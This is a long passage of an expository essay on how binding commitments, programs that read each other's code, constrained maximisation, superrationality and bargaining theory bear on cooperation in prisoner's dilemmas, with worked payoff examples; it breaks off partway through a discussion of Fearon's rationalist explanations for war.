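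The size of the payoffs matters as well as their order. If undercutting a high bidder paid 4 instead of 5, the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but each solo payoff would be 3. Mutual high bidding also gives each firm 3, so it could survive.

A joint contract that takes effect only when both firms have signed prevents either firm from binding itself alone. Each firm gets 3 if both sign and 1 if either refuses. But Jackson and Wilkie warn that one party may later make a new offer that undoes part of the contract, so the parties may need to rule out further side deals. Another safeguard is a contract that splits the total payoff evenly in every outcome, as the penalty of 2.5 does. Both firms then rank all four outcomes the same way, and neither can gain by changing the payoffs.

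Binding promises are harder to cancel in this model when there are more players. A player can commit to cooperating by promising to pay each of the others a large sum if it defects. With two players, the other can cancel this commitment by promising to return the money, but with three, a player who wants to cancel it has to return both payments while receiving only one. Jackson and Wilkie show that three or more players can support any outcome that all of them like at least as much as some equilibrium of the original game. A neutral party that holds deposits counts as the third player.

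Larger groups face a different problem if members can stay out of the negotiations. In *Confining the Coase Theorem*, Paltseva and Ellingsen find that negotiated contracts are efficient with two players, but not always with more. Some players stay out so that they can benefit from what the others agree to do, and the group provides too little of what everyone wants. Even an enforcer who can hold signatories to a contract may be unable to make anyone sign it.

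### Giving up the freedom to defect

The economist Thomas Schelling treated the ability to bind oneself as a source of power. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), he pointed out that a corporation benefits from its legal "right" to be sued, because few people would lend to a company they could not take to court. He concluded that a bargain requires enforceable promises whenever it leaves either side with an incentive to cheat.

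Without enforceable promises, even desperate parties may fail to reach a deal. Schelling gives the example of a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. The prisoner would gladly promise silence, but nothing would make him keep his word once he was free. One solution is for the prisoner to reveal something about himself that the kidnapper could use to blackmail him into staying silent.

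Schelling also showed that cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma requires both players to be able to bind themselves if they choose at the same time, but only one promise if they choose in turn. Suppose Firm B binds itself to bid high if Firm A openly bids high first, and to bid low otherwise. Firm A then gets 3 by bidding high and 1 by bidding low, so it bids high without having promised anything.

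The same power can help one side take more of the gains. Schelling imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for it. If the seller would rather accept $16,000 than keep the house, the buyer gets his price. The seller could, however, pay the third party to cancel the bet. If the seller has made a similar commitment to accept no less than $19,000, there is no sale. Likewise, in the game of chicken, one driver's commitment can make the other yield, but if both commit at once, they can crash.

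Some commitments need no continuing enforcer because they remove the opportunity or the reason to defect. For example, two countries that want to keep an island out of military use can destroy whatever makes it useful. Where an enforcer is necessary, the agreement must depend on something the enforcer can observe. Someone who buys a vote in a secret ballot cannot check how the voter voted, so Schelling suggests making payment depend on who wins the election. This is only a partial solution, since one voter has little influence on the result.

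Schelling also proposed dividing a large exchange into small ones. If two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross provided that the other does, whoever gives first risks a million dollars. If they alternate small donations, neither risks more than one instalment at a time. This turns a single game into a repeated one. Because both know which instalment is last, cooperation can still unravel unless they expect further dealings or each thinks the other might keep the agreement anyway.

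### Pledges that bind only if others pledge

In a larger group, people who would contribute to a project may fear that too few others will. An assurance contract deals with this fear by making each pledge binding only if enough people pledge. *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) gives the example of a town that must build a dike six feet high to stop a flood. A townsperson who helps while the others stay at home loses 100. If everyone helps, each gets 900, but someone who stays at home while the others build gets 950.

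The townspeople therefore have two reasons not to help. They might waste their effort, and they might get the dike without helping. If the mayor announces that work will begin only when enough people turn up, nobody risks losing 100, but each person still prefers 950 to 900. If the mayor instead requires everyone to agree, nobody can free-ride, because a single refusal stops the work.

Everyone signing is now an equilibrium, but so is everyone refusing, since one signature achieves nothing without the rest. For a town of 25 people, Tabarrok counts more than 33 million equilibria, only one of which produces a dike. If signing takes even a small effort, such as a walk to the town hall, the only two equilibria left are the one where everyone signs and the one where no one does.

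Tabarrok's dominant assurance contract removes the bad equilibria by rewarding people who sign if the contract fails. Suppose five townspeople each value the dike at 100, and an entrepreneur can build it for 400. She offers all five the same contract. If all of them sign, each pays her 90 and she builds the dike. If anyone refuses, she builds nothing and pays 5 to each person who signed. One townsperson's payoffs are:

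| | All four others sign | At least one other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Sign** | 100 − 90 = 10 | 5 |
| **Refuse** | 0 | 0 |

Signing is better in both columns, so it is a dominant strategy. All five sign, the entrepreneur makes a profit of 450 − 400 = 50, and she never pays the bonus. Competition from other entrepreneurs could push the price down to 80 each, which just covers the cost.

The example depends on requiring all five signatures. If four were enough, a person who expected the other four to sign would get 100 by refusing and only 10 by signing. But requiring unanimity gives everyone a veto, which is risky for an entrepreneur who doesn't know how much people value the dike. A townsperson who valued it at 60 would refuse to pay 90 if he expected the others to sign, and the entrepreneur would owe the other four a total of 20.

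Tabarrok also analyses this kind of uncertainty. In one case, he assumes that a large population's valuations are spread evenly between zero and a maximum, and ignores the cost of building. The most profitable contract then requires about half the people to sign, and it succeeds only about half the time.

The bonus has still worked in the laboratory. Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) describes an experiment in which a project could go ahead only if several owners agreed to sell, and owners could earn more by holding out. By the second half of the sessions, the bonus had raised the number of sales by 35 per cent, and groups met the threshold for going ahead nearly twice as often as without it.

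Tabarrok assumes that the courts will make the entrepreneur pay the bonus, much as a lottery has to pay its winners. The signatories must also pay their share if the contract succeeds. A bare pledge isn't legally enforced in this way, though in a stag hunt it may not need to be.

A conditional pledge does not solve a prisoner's dilemma on its own, however. Suppose two construction firms each pledge to bid high if the other makes the same pledge. Both pledges take effect, but when the firms submit their sealed bids, bidding low is still each firm's dominant strategy, because the pledges depend only on what the other firm promised and the payoffs depend on what it bids. Someone must therefore check the bids and punish a breach, or take control of the choice in advance, as a crowdfunding site does when it collects the money before a project starts. The same applies when an AI company offers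 to slow down if its rivals do.

Sometimes customers do the checking. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of shops that promise to match any competitor's lower price. A rival that cuts its price then wins few customers, because shoppers can demand the same price from their usual shop. In the pricing models the paper cites, these promises make it a dominant strategy for every seller to charge the monopoly price.

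### Programs that read each other

Players could also have computer programs choose for them. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) considers a game in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing. He defines a program equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, meaning that no player can gain by submitting a different one.

For the prisoner's dilemma, he proposes a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. If both construction firms submit it, the texts match and each firm gets 3. If one firm submits anything else, the texts differ and the other firm's program bids low. The firm that switched then gets 1 if its program bids low and 0 if it bids high. Switching therefore lowers its payoff by at least 2, even though the firms meet only once.

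The computer acts as the enforcer by running the programs as submitted, so neither firm can make its program look cooperative and then choose a low bid after the other side has read it. A player that submits a different program changes what the other player's program does. This setup differs from superrationality, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's term for the idea that rational players should cooperate simply because they reason alike.

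However, cooperation that depends on matching texts is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that even an irrelevant comment in one copy makes the other program defect. Two teams that wrote equally cooperative programs in different ways would each get 1.

A program could instead simulate the other one and copy its choice, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise simulates the other program's play against it and copies the result. When two of these programs play each other, the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates outright, and every program back up the chain copies that choice. If the probability is 5 per cent, a program that always defects averages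 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2 against it, compared with 3 for mutual cooperation. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, note that such programs are relatively robust because they respond in the same way to any two programs that behave identically.

### Cooperation by proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses proof instead of simulation. Its program FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. When two FairBots meet, each one's cooperation seems to depend on the other's, so mutual defection looks just as possible as mutual cooperation.

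The answer comes from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. For any statement P, if a formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can also prove P. To apply the theorem, let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. If A is provable, the second FairBot will find the proof and cooperate, so B is true. Likewise, if B is provable, A is true.
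2. Suppose "A and B" is provable. Then A and B are each provable separately, so by the first step both are true.
3. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it can prove "if 'A and B' is provable, then 'A and B' is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove "A and B". Each FairBot finds a proof that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate.

The second step only supposes that a proof exists, and Löb's theorem turns this supposition into an actual proof. The argument also works when the two programs have different text. Barasz and colleagues show that FairBots written in different programming languages cooperate, as do some that use different formal systems. The original argument places no limit on the length of the search, but FairBots with a limit also cooperate if the limit is high enough.

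If the formal system proves only true statements, it cannot prove that a defecting program will cooperate, so FairBot defects and the defecting program gets 1. A program that cooperates gets 3 if FairBot can prove that it will cooperate, and 0 otherwise. Since no program can get more than 3 against FairBot, neither player gains by switching from FairBot to another program, and the pair of FairBots is a program equilibrium.

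Against a program that cooperates unconditionally, FairBot gets 3 when it could safely defect and get 5. The same paper introduces PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but defects against unconditional cooperators.

### How far transparency helps

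When programs can read each other, cooperation is possible but not inevitable. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, because neither player could get more than 1 by submitting a different program. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can support any combination of strategies that gives every player at least its minimax payoff. The folk theorem allows a similar range in repeated games, but it requires patient players. In both cases, players still have to choose among many equilibria.

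No program is best against every opponent either, because for any program, someone could write another that defects against it and cooperates with all others. In games with several good outcomes, programs like FairBot also don't determine which one the players should choose. Two companies whose programs could each prove that the other would cooperate might still disagree about how to divide the gains.

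The most serious doubt is whether real actors can be transparent enough. Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code artificial, and say the proofs might take too long to compute in practice. They think companies and governments may be more like their programs than individual people are, but caution that applying the theorems to them would not be straightforward. For example, a company can publish its decision rules, but its board can usually change them.

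Cooper and colleagues suggest that program games can model interactions between AI agents or mutually transparent institutions. For AI agents, each side would need assurance that the code it inspected is the code that will run. It would also have to predict what that code will do, which is difficult if the code is a large neural network, even with full access to it.

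## Is it rational to keep a bargain that it would pay to break?

Contracts, deposits and programs that run as submitted remove the chance to defect, or the gain from it. Philosophers have long asked whether a self-interested person could have reason to cooperate without them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts David Hume's example of two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Both would gain by working together on each harvest. But once the first farmer's corn is in, he would rather stay at home than work in his neighbour's field. The neighbour foresees this and refuses to help, and both lose their harvests.

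Suppose the neighbour does help, in return for a promise, and nobody will ever punish the first farmer for breaking it. The dispute is over whether it is rational for the farmer to keep his promise if he has considered everything he cares about, including any wish to keep his word, and still finds that he would be better off breaking it.

### Hobbes and the Fool

Thomas Hobbes addressed this question in *Of Other Laws of Nature*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651). He held that justice consists in keeping valid covenants, and that covenants become valid only when a civil power can compel people to keep them. He imagined a Fool who says in his heart that there is no such thing as justice. The Fool makes bargains but thinks it reasonable to break one whenever doing so benefits him.

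In his reply to the Fool, Hobbes considered cases where the other side has already done its part, or where some power will make it do so. He argued that breaking a covenant in these cases is foreseeably dangerous, and that getting away with it by luck does not make it reasonable. He added that people need allies to survive, and that no alliance would knowingly accept a man who thinks it reasonable to betray those who help him. Such a man could join only if the others misjudged him, and he would be unwise to rely on that.

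Most of Hobbes's reply is about reputation, so it succeeds or fails for the same reasons as cooperation in repeated games. It gives the farmer no reason to keep his promise if the breach is certain to stay secret or he is about to leave the country. Hobbes could answer that such certainty is rare, but that would only show that keeping promises is a good general rule. Hume later described a "sensible knave" who observes the general rule and takes advantage of all the exceptions.

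Hobbes's remark about alliances also suggests a different argument. The allies reject the Fool for how he thinks, which they might detect before he breaks any promise. If they do, his way of thinking harms him even in a bargain he will make only once.

### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

The philosopher David Gauthier developed this second argument, although in 1967 he had written that a person who needs a non-moral reason for being moral cannot have one. He retracted that claim in *The Incompleat Egoist* (Gauthier, 1983) and gave the full theory in *Morals by agreement* (Gauthier, 1986).

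The 1983 lecture begins by rejecting the argument that a defector chooses badly because everyone does badly when everyone defects. Each defector is still making the best reply to the others. An egoist might even preach against egoism to get others to cooperate while continuing to defect. To convince an individual egoist, Gauthier needed to show that her own way of choosing makes her worse off. He argued that it does so by limiting the opportunities that other people offer her.

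A straightforward maximiser always picks the act with the highest payoff for itself. A constrained maximiser cooperates with those it expects to cooperate, provided the terms are close to fair, and otherwise acts like a straightforward maximiser. For Gauthier, fair terms are those that rational bargainers would accept. Each party measures its concession as a fraction of the most it could have gained from the deal, and the terms keep the largest such fraction as small as possible.

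If everyone can see everyone else's disposition, two constrained maximisers with the construction firms' payoffs will cooperate and get 3 each. Others will always defect against a straightforward maximiser, who will get 1. This advantage does not depend on reputation. Gauthier argues that even a woman who knows she will face such a choice only once in her life would do better as a constrained maximiser.

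Perfect visibility of dispositions is a strong assumption. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) repeats his objection to an early version of the theory, that people would do even better to look trustworthy while remaining ready to cheat. Gauthier answered that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions fairly well but not perfectly. He then worked out how well people must judge each other for constraint to benefit them.

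Set the payoff for exploiting a cooperator at 1 and the payoff for being exploited at 0. Let u′ be the payoff when both defect and u″ the payoff when both cooperate, so that u′ is less than u″ and both lie between 0 and 1. Three probabilities complete the model:

- r is the chance that a randomly chosen person is a constrained maximiser.
- p is the chance that two constrained maximisers who meet will recognise each other and cooperate.
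- q is the chance that a constrained maximiser who meets a straightforward one will fail to recognise it but be recognised, and so be exploited.

In all other encounters, both players defect and get u′. A constrained maximiser therefore expects

u′ + rp(u″ − u′) − (1 − r)qu′.

The second term is its gain from cooperating with its own kind, and the third its loss from being exploited. A straightforward maximiser expects u′ + rq(1 − u′), since it gains only when it exploits someone. Constraint pays if the first sum is larger. Subtracting u′ from both and dividing by rq(u″ − u′) gives Gauthier's condition:

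p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′/[r(u″ − u′)].

The first term on the right is the gain from exploiting someone divided by the gain from cooperating, and is always above 1. The second reflects the danger from straightforward maximisers, which grows as constrained ones become rarer. If u′ is 1/3, u″ is 2/3 and half the population is constrained, the terms are 2 and 1, so p/q must exceed 3. So if constrained maximisers recognise each other 60 per cent of the time, straightforward ones must exploit them less than 20 per cent of the time. If only a tenth of the population is constrained, p/q must exceed 11. With the construction firms' payoffs and an evenly divided population, the threshold is 2.5.

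The condition takes everyone else's disposition as given, which limits what it proves. If nobody else is constrained, a lone constrained maximiser gains nothing from its disposition and risks exploitation, so a population of straightforward maximisers is also in equilibrium. If p/q is 5 in the example above, constraint is the better choice only once more than a quarter of the population has adopted it. Choosing a disposition is then like joining a stag hunt. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, improves the model by allowing for accidental exploitation, but still concludes that the argument may apply only to a single actor joining a population of simple rule-followers, who do not themselves choose rationally.

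It is also doubtful that constrained maximisation is the best disposition for a self-interested player. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes work by Peter Danielson, who wrote programs that approximate such dispositions. One of them, the reciprocal cooperator, cooperates only with players who would cooperate if it cooperated and defect if it defected. It did as well as a constrained maximiser against most opponents, and better against unconditional cooperators, which it exploited. So even if Gauthier is right that self-interest recommends some kind of conditional cooperation, it may not recommend the kind that people would call moral.

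### Useful dispositions and rational acts

Suppose that the first farmer has become a constrained maximiser, and his neighbour has noticed this and helped him harvest his corn. He would now lose nothing by breaking his promise. Gauthier holds that he should keep it, because an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that benefits the person who has it. Parfit replies that a person can have good reason to acquire a disposition that it is irrational to act on.

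His main example concerns threats. Two people on a desert island can read each other's intentions. One has a bomb and keeps threatening to set it off unless the other obeys. The victim protects himself by becoming someone who ignores all threats, since there is no point in threatening such a person. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to blow them both up unless the victim hands over a coconut. If the victim acts on his disposition, he will die. Gauthier at first accepted that refusing would be rational, because the victim had good reason to acquire the disposition.

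Gauthier later added that the person must still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made his life go better. Parfit changes the story to meet this requirement. Ignoring threats once saved the victim's life, so he has gained from the disposition overall. Rescuers have just landed, so he will soon be free if he gives up the coconut, and it would still be absurd for him to refuse.

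Defenders of the theory could avoid this result by holding that a person should act on a disposition only while having it is in his interest. But the theory would then no longer imply that the farmer should keep his promise. Being trustworthy benefited him while his neighbour was deciding whether to help. When it is time to repay that help, he would do better to lose the disposition for a day if he has no other bargain to negotiate.

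Gauthier also argued that people who rationally adopt a policy cannot consistently reject the acts it requires. Parfit answers that the farmer got his neighbour's help by having the disposition at the time. The later act did not contribute to that success and is only an unwelcome side effect. Parfit illustrates an extreme implication of Gauthier's view with a case from Schelling, in which a man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane so that a robber cannot coerce him. The robber sees him take it and knows that threats are now useless. If the man then burns his own manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, Gauthier's view implies that this is rational because the act comes from a useful state of mind.

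Another defence is that people may be unable to intend an act they consider irrational. If so, the farmer could win his neighbour's trust only by believing that keeping promises is rational. Parfit replies that a useful belief may still be false. Gauthier himself had imagined a demon who rewards false beliefs about rationality, and accepted that the rewards would not make them true.

In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, an eccentric billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight tonight, intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make them ill for a day. The intention alone earns the money, so by the afternoon they have no reason to drink. *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle* considers Gauthier's view that drinking is rational because it was rational to form the intention, and finds that his argument cannot rule out a rational intention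 to do something irrational.

Claiming that the farmer is unable to break his word does not show that keeping it is rational. Parfit argues that a strong disposition may excuse an act but cannot make it rational. This claim would also defeat Gauthier's purpose, which MacIntosh describes in *Two Gauthiers?* as justifying voluntary compliance with moral principles.

Parfit's objection seems decisive against the claim that self-interest alone makes each act of promise-keeping rational. By 2013 Gauthier had stopped describing cooperators as maximisers who constrain themselves. He argued instead that rational people aim directly at Pareto-optimal outcomes, but the Fool has no reason to accept that standard. Much of the practical advice is unaffected by Parfit's objection. He agrees that, under the ordinary theory of self-interest, people should become trustworthy if that will benefit them, even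 though they will later do things that are irrational under the same theory. A farmer who has really become trustworthy will help his neighbour even when the theory implies that helping is irrational, but the neighbour has reason to worry about a farmer who can reconsider once his own corn is in.

### Can other people tell?

The economist Ken Binmore disputes an earlier step, the assumption that other people can see a person's disposition. In *Why Cooperate* (2006), he calls this the Transparent Disposition Fallacy and finds it in Gauthier's book and in Robert Frank's *Passions within Reason*. He notes that Darwin considered the idea at length and rejected it for much the same reasons as game theorists do.

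According to the objection, people can benefit in the way Gauthier describes only if they can bind their future choices by an effort of will and others can tell whether they have done so. If both are possible, the players are no longer in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma but in a larger game, in which each first makes a visible commitment and then acts on it, much as in a program equilibrium. We can't conclude anything about the original game from the fact that cooperation can be an equilibrium of the larger one. Binmore therefore complains in *Game Theory and the Social Contract* that much of the literature gives a faulty analysis of an irrelevant game.

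Gauthier could accept this description and argue that people often are in the larger game. He said that whether they can recognise each other well enough is an empirical question, and conceded that constraint may be a disadvantage if they cannot. He expected constrained maximisers to get better at recognising one another because they have so much to gain. But cheats have just as much reason to improve their disguises, so p/q need not rise. Gauthier also suggested that some people may find the strain of pretending too great, which would make honesty the better policy for them, but not for people who lie easily and well.

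The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks why anyone should expect intentions, even visible ones, to last once there is a benefit in ignoring them. A neighbour may see today that the farmer sincerely intends to help tomorrow, but the farmer could still change his mind before then.

### Playing against a copy

Hofstadter's idea of superrationality starts from the symmetry of the game and does not require players to see each other's dispositions. If two players face the same payoffs, both are rational and both know this, then whatever reasoning persuades one will also persuade the other, so they will make the same choice. The only possible outcomes are then mutual cooperation (3, 3) and mutual defection (1, 1), and since both players prefer the first, both should cooperate. *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay that defends this argument, notes that people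 tend to find it more intuitive when the other player is an atom-by-atom replica of themselves.

Symmetry shows that perfectly rational players will make the same choice, but not which choice they will make. If defection is rational, both will defect and get 1. Both would be better off if cooperation were rational, but, as with Gauthier's demon, that benefit does not make cooperation rational.

A more careful version of the argument uses evidential decision theory, on which a player should choose the act with the highest expected payoff given that she performs it. She should therefore treat her own choice as evidence about the other player's. Let s be the chance that the other player makes the same choice as she does, whichever she makes. With the construction firms' payoffs, she expects 3s from cooperating and s + 5(1 − s) = 5 − 4s from defecting, so cooperating is better if s is above 5/7,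 or about 71 per cent. An exact copy of her would meet this condition, and so would many imperfect copies.

How similar the players must be for cooperation to have the higher expected payoff depends on the game. The ratio s/(1 − s) must exceed the difference between the payoffs from exploiting and being exploited, divided by the difference between the payoffs from mutual cooperation and mutual defection. In the construction game this threshold is 5/2, so s must be above about 71 per cent. If instead each player decides whether to give the other a million dollars, and receives a thousand dollars for refusing, s need only be above 50.05 per cent.

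The million-dollar version has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a player can take only a closed box, or take both it and an open box that holds a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if he expected her to take only that box, and nothing if he expected her to take both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the arguments for taking one box match those for cooperating with a near-copy, and the arguments for taking both match those for defecting.

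Causal decision theorists reject the evidential calculation because the player's choice does not affect what her copy does. If the copy will cooperate with probability c whatever she does, she expects 3c from cooperating and 1 + 4c from defecting. Defecting is better by 1 + c, however similar the two players are. Causal theorists accept that pairs of copies who cooperate end up richer than pairs who defect, but they say that the cooperators benefit from having cooperative copies and that each could have done better still by defecting.

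A causal theorist could still recommend committing to cooperate before the copy is made. If a woman knows that someone will copy her tomorrow and make her play against the copy, becoming a committed cooperator today would cause both of them to cooperate. Once the copy exists, she has the same reason to defect as the farmer whose corn is already harvested. The case for cooperating with a copy therefore depends on which theory of rational choice is right, and philosophers still disagree about that.

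Even on the evidential theory, ordinary resemblance between people may not be enough to make cooperating rational. If nine people in ten defect, two strangers will make the same choice 82 per cent of the time, well above the threshold of 5/7. But if their choices are independent, one stranger's cooperation does not make the other's more likely, and cooperating yields an expected 0.3 against 1.4 for defecting. The threshold applies only when a match is equally likely whichever choice the player makes.

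More generally, let a be the chance that the other player cooperates if she cooperates, and b the chance that he cooperates if she defects. She should cooperate only if 3a is greater than 1 + 4b. If b is 10 per cent, a must be above about 47 per cent. If b is 50 per cent or more, no value of a is high enough. Real twins do cooperate more than strangers, according to the encyclopedia, but nothing suggests that they reason this way. To use the argument, a player would need evidence that the other will choose as she does in this particular case, and a shared upbringing or a record of agreeing on other matters is only weak evidence.

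## Why do bargains that would benefit everyone fail?

Parties often fail to agree on a bargain even when all of them would gain from it. Economists have mainly studied this failure in trade, and political scientists in war.

### Dividing the gain

Suppose two parties can share 10 if they agree. If they don't, the first gets 0 and the second gets 4, which are called their disagreement payoffs. Both benefit from any split that gives the first more than 0 and the second more than 4, but they prefer different splits.

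Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what deal two rational people with equal bargaining skill would make if each knew the other's preferences. He assumed that they would never choose a deal if another was better for both, and that they would gain equally if their positions were identical. He also assumed that removing options they would not have chosen, or changing the scale used to measure either person's payoffs, would not change the deal. The only rule that meets all these conditions is to choose the deal that maximises the product of the two people's gains over what each would get without a deal.

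If the first party gets x, it gains x, while the second gets 10 − x and gains 6 − x. The product x(6 − x) is largest when x is 3, so the first party gets 3, the second gets 7, and each gains 3. Nash showed that the parties' money gains are always equal when they can pay each other freely and value money in proportion to its amount.

Other reasonable conditions lead to other splits. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a rule that gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. In the example above, both rules give 3 and 7. But suppose the first party has no use for more than 4. Nash's rule still gives it 3, because this only rules out splits the parties would not have chosen. The most the parties could gain is now 4 and 6, so Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gives them gains of 2.4 and 3.6, for a split of 2.4 and 7.6. Each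 party can therefore defend the rule that favours it, and they may argue until the opportunity has passed.

A party can also increase its share by raising its disagreement payoff. If the disagreement payoffs are d₁ and d₂, Nash's rule gives the first party (10 + d₁ − d₂)/2. Each party therefore gains half of whatever it adds to its own disagreement payoff or takes away from the other's.

Suppose each party can spend 0.6 to raise its disagreement payoff by 2. A company might do this by lining up another supplier, and a state by buying weapons. If only the first party spends, the split moves from 3 and 7 to 4 and 6, and that party gains 0.4 after the expense. If both spend, the split stays at 3 and 7 and each loses 0.6. Spending is still each party's dominant strategy, because a party that holds back while the other spends loses 1 instead of 0.6. The parties are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma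 before they start to negotiate, and costly preparation for conflict can be rational even if both are sure they will reach a deal.

### Coase's claim

An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on someone who did not choose it, such as the damage that straying cattle do to a neighbour's crops. Coase (1960) argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* that the people involved will reach the most valuable use of their resources by bargaining, whichever of them the law favours. His argument requires clearly defined legal rights and costless bargaining.

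In one of his examples, a farmer spends $10 to grow a crop worth $12. A neighbour's cattle destroy $3 worth of it, but the neighbour earns enough from them to keep them anyway. Planting therefore loses the two of them $1 overall, because it costs $10 and leaves $9 worth of crops. If the neighbour has to pay for the damage, he will offer the farmer up to $3 not to plant, and the farmer will accept anything above the $2 he would have made. If the neighbour doesn't have to pay, the farmer would bear the $1 loss himself, so he stops planting anyway. The land is left empty in both cases, and the law affects only who pays.

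Coase called costless bargaining a very unrealistic assumption. People have to find each other, negotiate, write a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. He thought government regulation might work better than private deals when smoke affects many people.

Coase also recognised that the neighbour might enlarge his herd just to extract a bigger payment. He regarded this as a preliminary that does not affect how the land is finally used. He may be right, but the extra cattle cost money to buy and feed, just as unused weapons cost money.

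Economists later turned this argument into the "Coase theorem", which they have stated in dozens of ways. Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, finds that its truth depends on what counts as a cost of bargaining. If the term covers only things such as meetings and paperwork, the theorem is false, because parties may still bluff or hold out for more. If it covers everything that could prevent a beneficial deal, including ignorance of what the other side wants, the theorem is nearly true by definition. Anyone who expects two parties to reach a mutually beneficial bargain therefore needs to show that these obstacles are small.

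### What each side hides

A seller usually knows the lowest price she would accept, but not the highest price the buyer would pay. She has a reason to exaggerate what the object is worth to her, and the buyer has a reason to understate its worth to him. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that bargaining rules generally cannot overcome this problem.

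Their theorem concerns one buyer, one seller and one indivisible object. The two people's values for the object are independent, and each knows only their own. Each value can lie anywhere within a certain range, and the two ranges overlap, so neither person can be sure that a trade is worthwhile. Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure can satisfy all of the following:

- the object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, and only then;
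- nobody who knows their own value expects to lose by taking part;
- no outsider adds money.

In the standard example, each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Both people write down a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint, and otherwise the seller keeps the object. In equilibrium, a seller with value s asks for 2s/3 + 1/4, and a buyer with value b offers 2b/3 + 1/12. They trade only if

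2b/3 + 1/12 ≥ 2s/3 + 1/4, which simplifies to b − s ≥ 1/4.

For example, if the object is worth 0.4 to the seller and 0.6 to the buyer, the seller asks for about 0.52 and the buyer offers about 0.48. They do not trade, although any price between 0.4 and 0.6 would have benefited both.

To measure the loss, let g be the gain from a trade, b − s. The probability density of a gain of size g is 1 − g, so small gains are more common than large ones. If every worthwhile trade took place, the expected gain would be the integral of g(1 − g) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6. Because trade takes place only when g is at least 1/4, the expected gain is instead the integral from 1/4 to 1, which is 9/64. The traders miss 7 of every 16 worthwhile trades, but they still realise about 84 per cent of the possible gain because the missed trades are those with the smallest gains.

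Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other voluntary procedure without a subsidy has an equilibrium with a higher expected gain in this example. An outsider could make every worthwhile trade happen by charging the buyer the seller's stated value and paying the seller the buyer's stated value. Neither would have a reason to lie, because each person's statement would affect whether they traded but not the price they themselves paid or received. But the outsider would lose b − s on every trade, for an expected loss of 1/6, which equals the total expected gain from trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no smaller subsidy is enough.

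A mediator who wants to make a profit would make matters worse. A broker who controls all trade between the buyer and seller profits most by allowing a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/2. By the same calculation, this halves the total gain to 1/12, including the broker's profit.

The theorem does not imply that every negotiation fails or that the losses are always large. If the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that at least half of the possible gain can still be achieved if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) drops the assumption that a person's wealth does not affect how much they would pay for the object, and finds that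 fully efficient trade is then possible if people's preferences do not depend too strongly on their private information. The loss also tends to disappear as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow, but this does not help two rival companies or states negotiating alone.

Private information also undermines Coase's claim that the starting point does not matter. In *Status Quo Bias in Bargaining*, McKelvey and Page (2000) found that, for a class of bargaining problems, even the most efficient procedure favours the status quo. Whoever holds a right at the start is then more likely to keep it than if everyone knew its value to each side.

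### Why states fight

Wars are costly, so two states should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, illustrates this with two states dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the full $100. War is therefore worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each, and any split that gives each more than $30 is better for both.

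More generally, suppose the stake is worth 1, state A would win a war with probability p, and war would cost the two states c_A and c_B. If neither state likes risk for its own sake, both prefer peace whenever A's share is between p − c_A and p + c_B. This bargaining range exists even if one side is much stronger, although the stronger side gets more. Fearon argued that rational states are rarely in deadlock, where no settlement is better for both than war, although many scholars had assumed they could be. He argued that a theory of war has to explain why states fail to agree on a settlement within the range, and gave three possible reasons.

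**Private information and bluffing.** If both states are certain that they would win, each values war at $80, so no division of $100 satisfies both. But at least one of them is wrong, and they could discover this by sharing what they know. Fearon argues that they don't because each has a reason to mislead the other.

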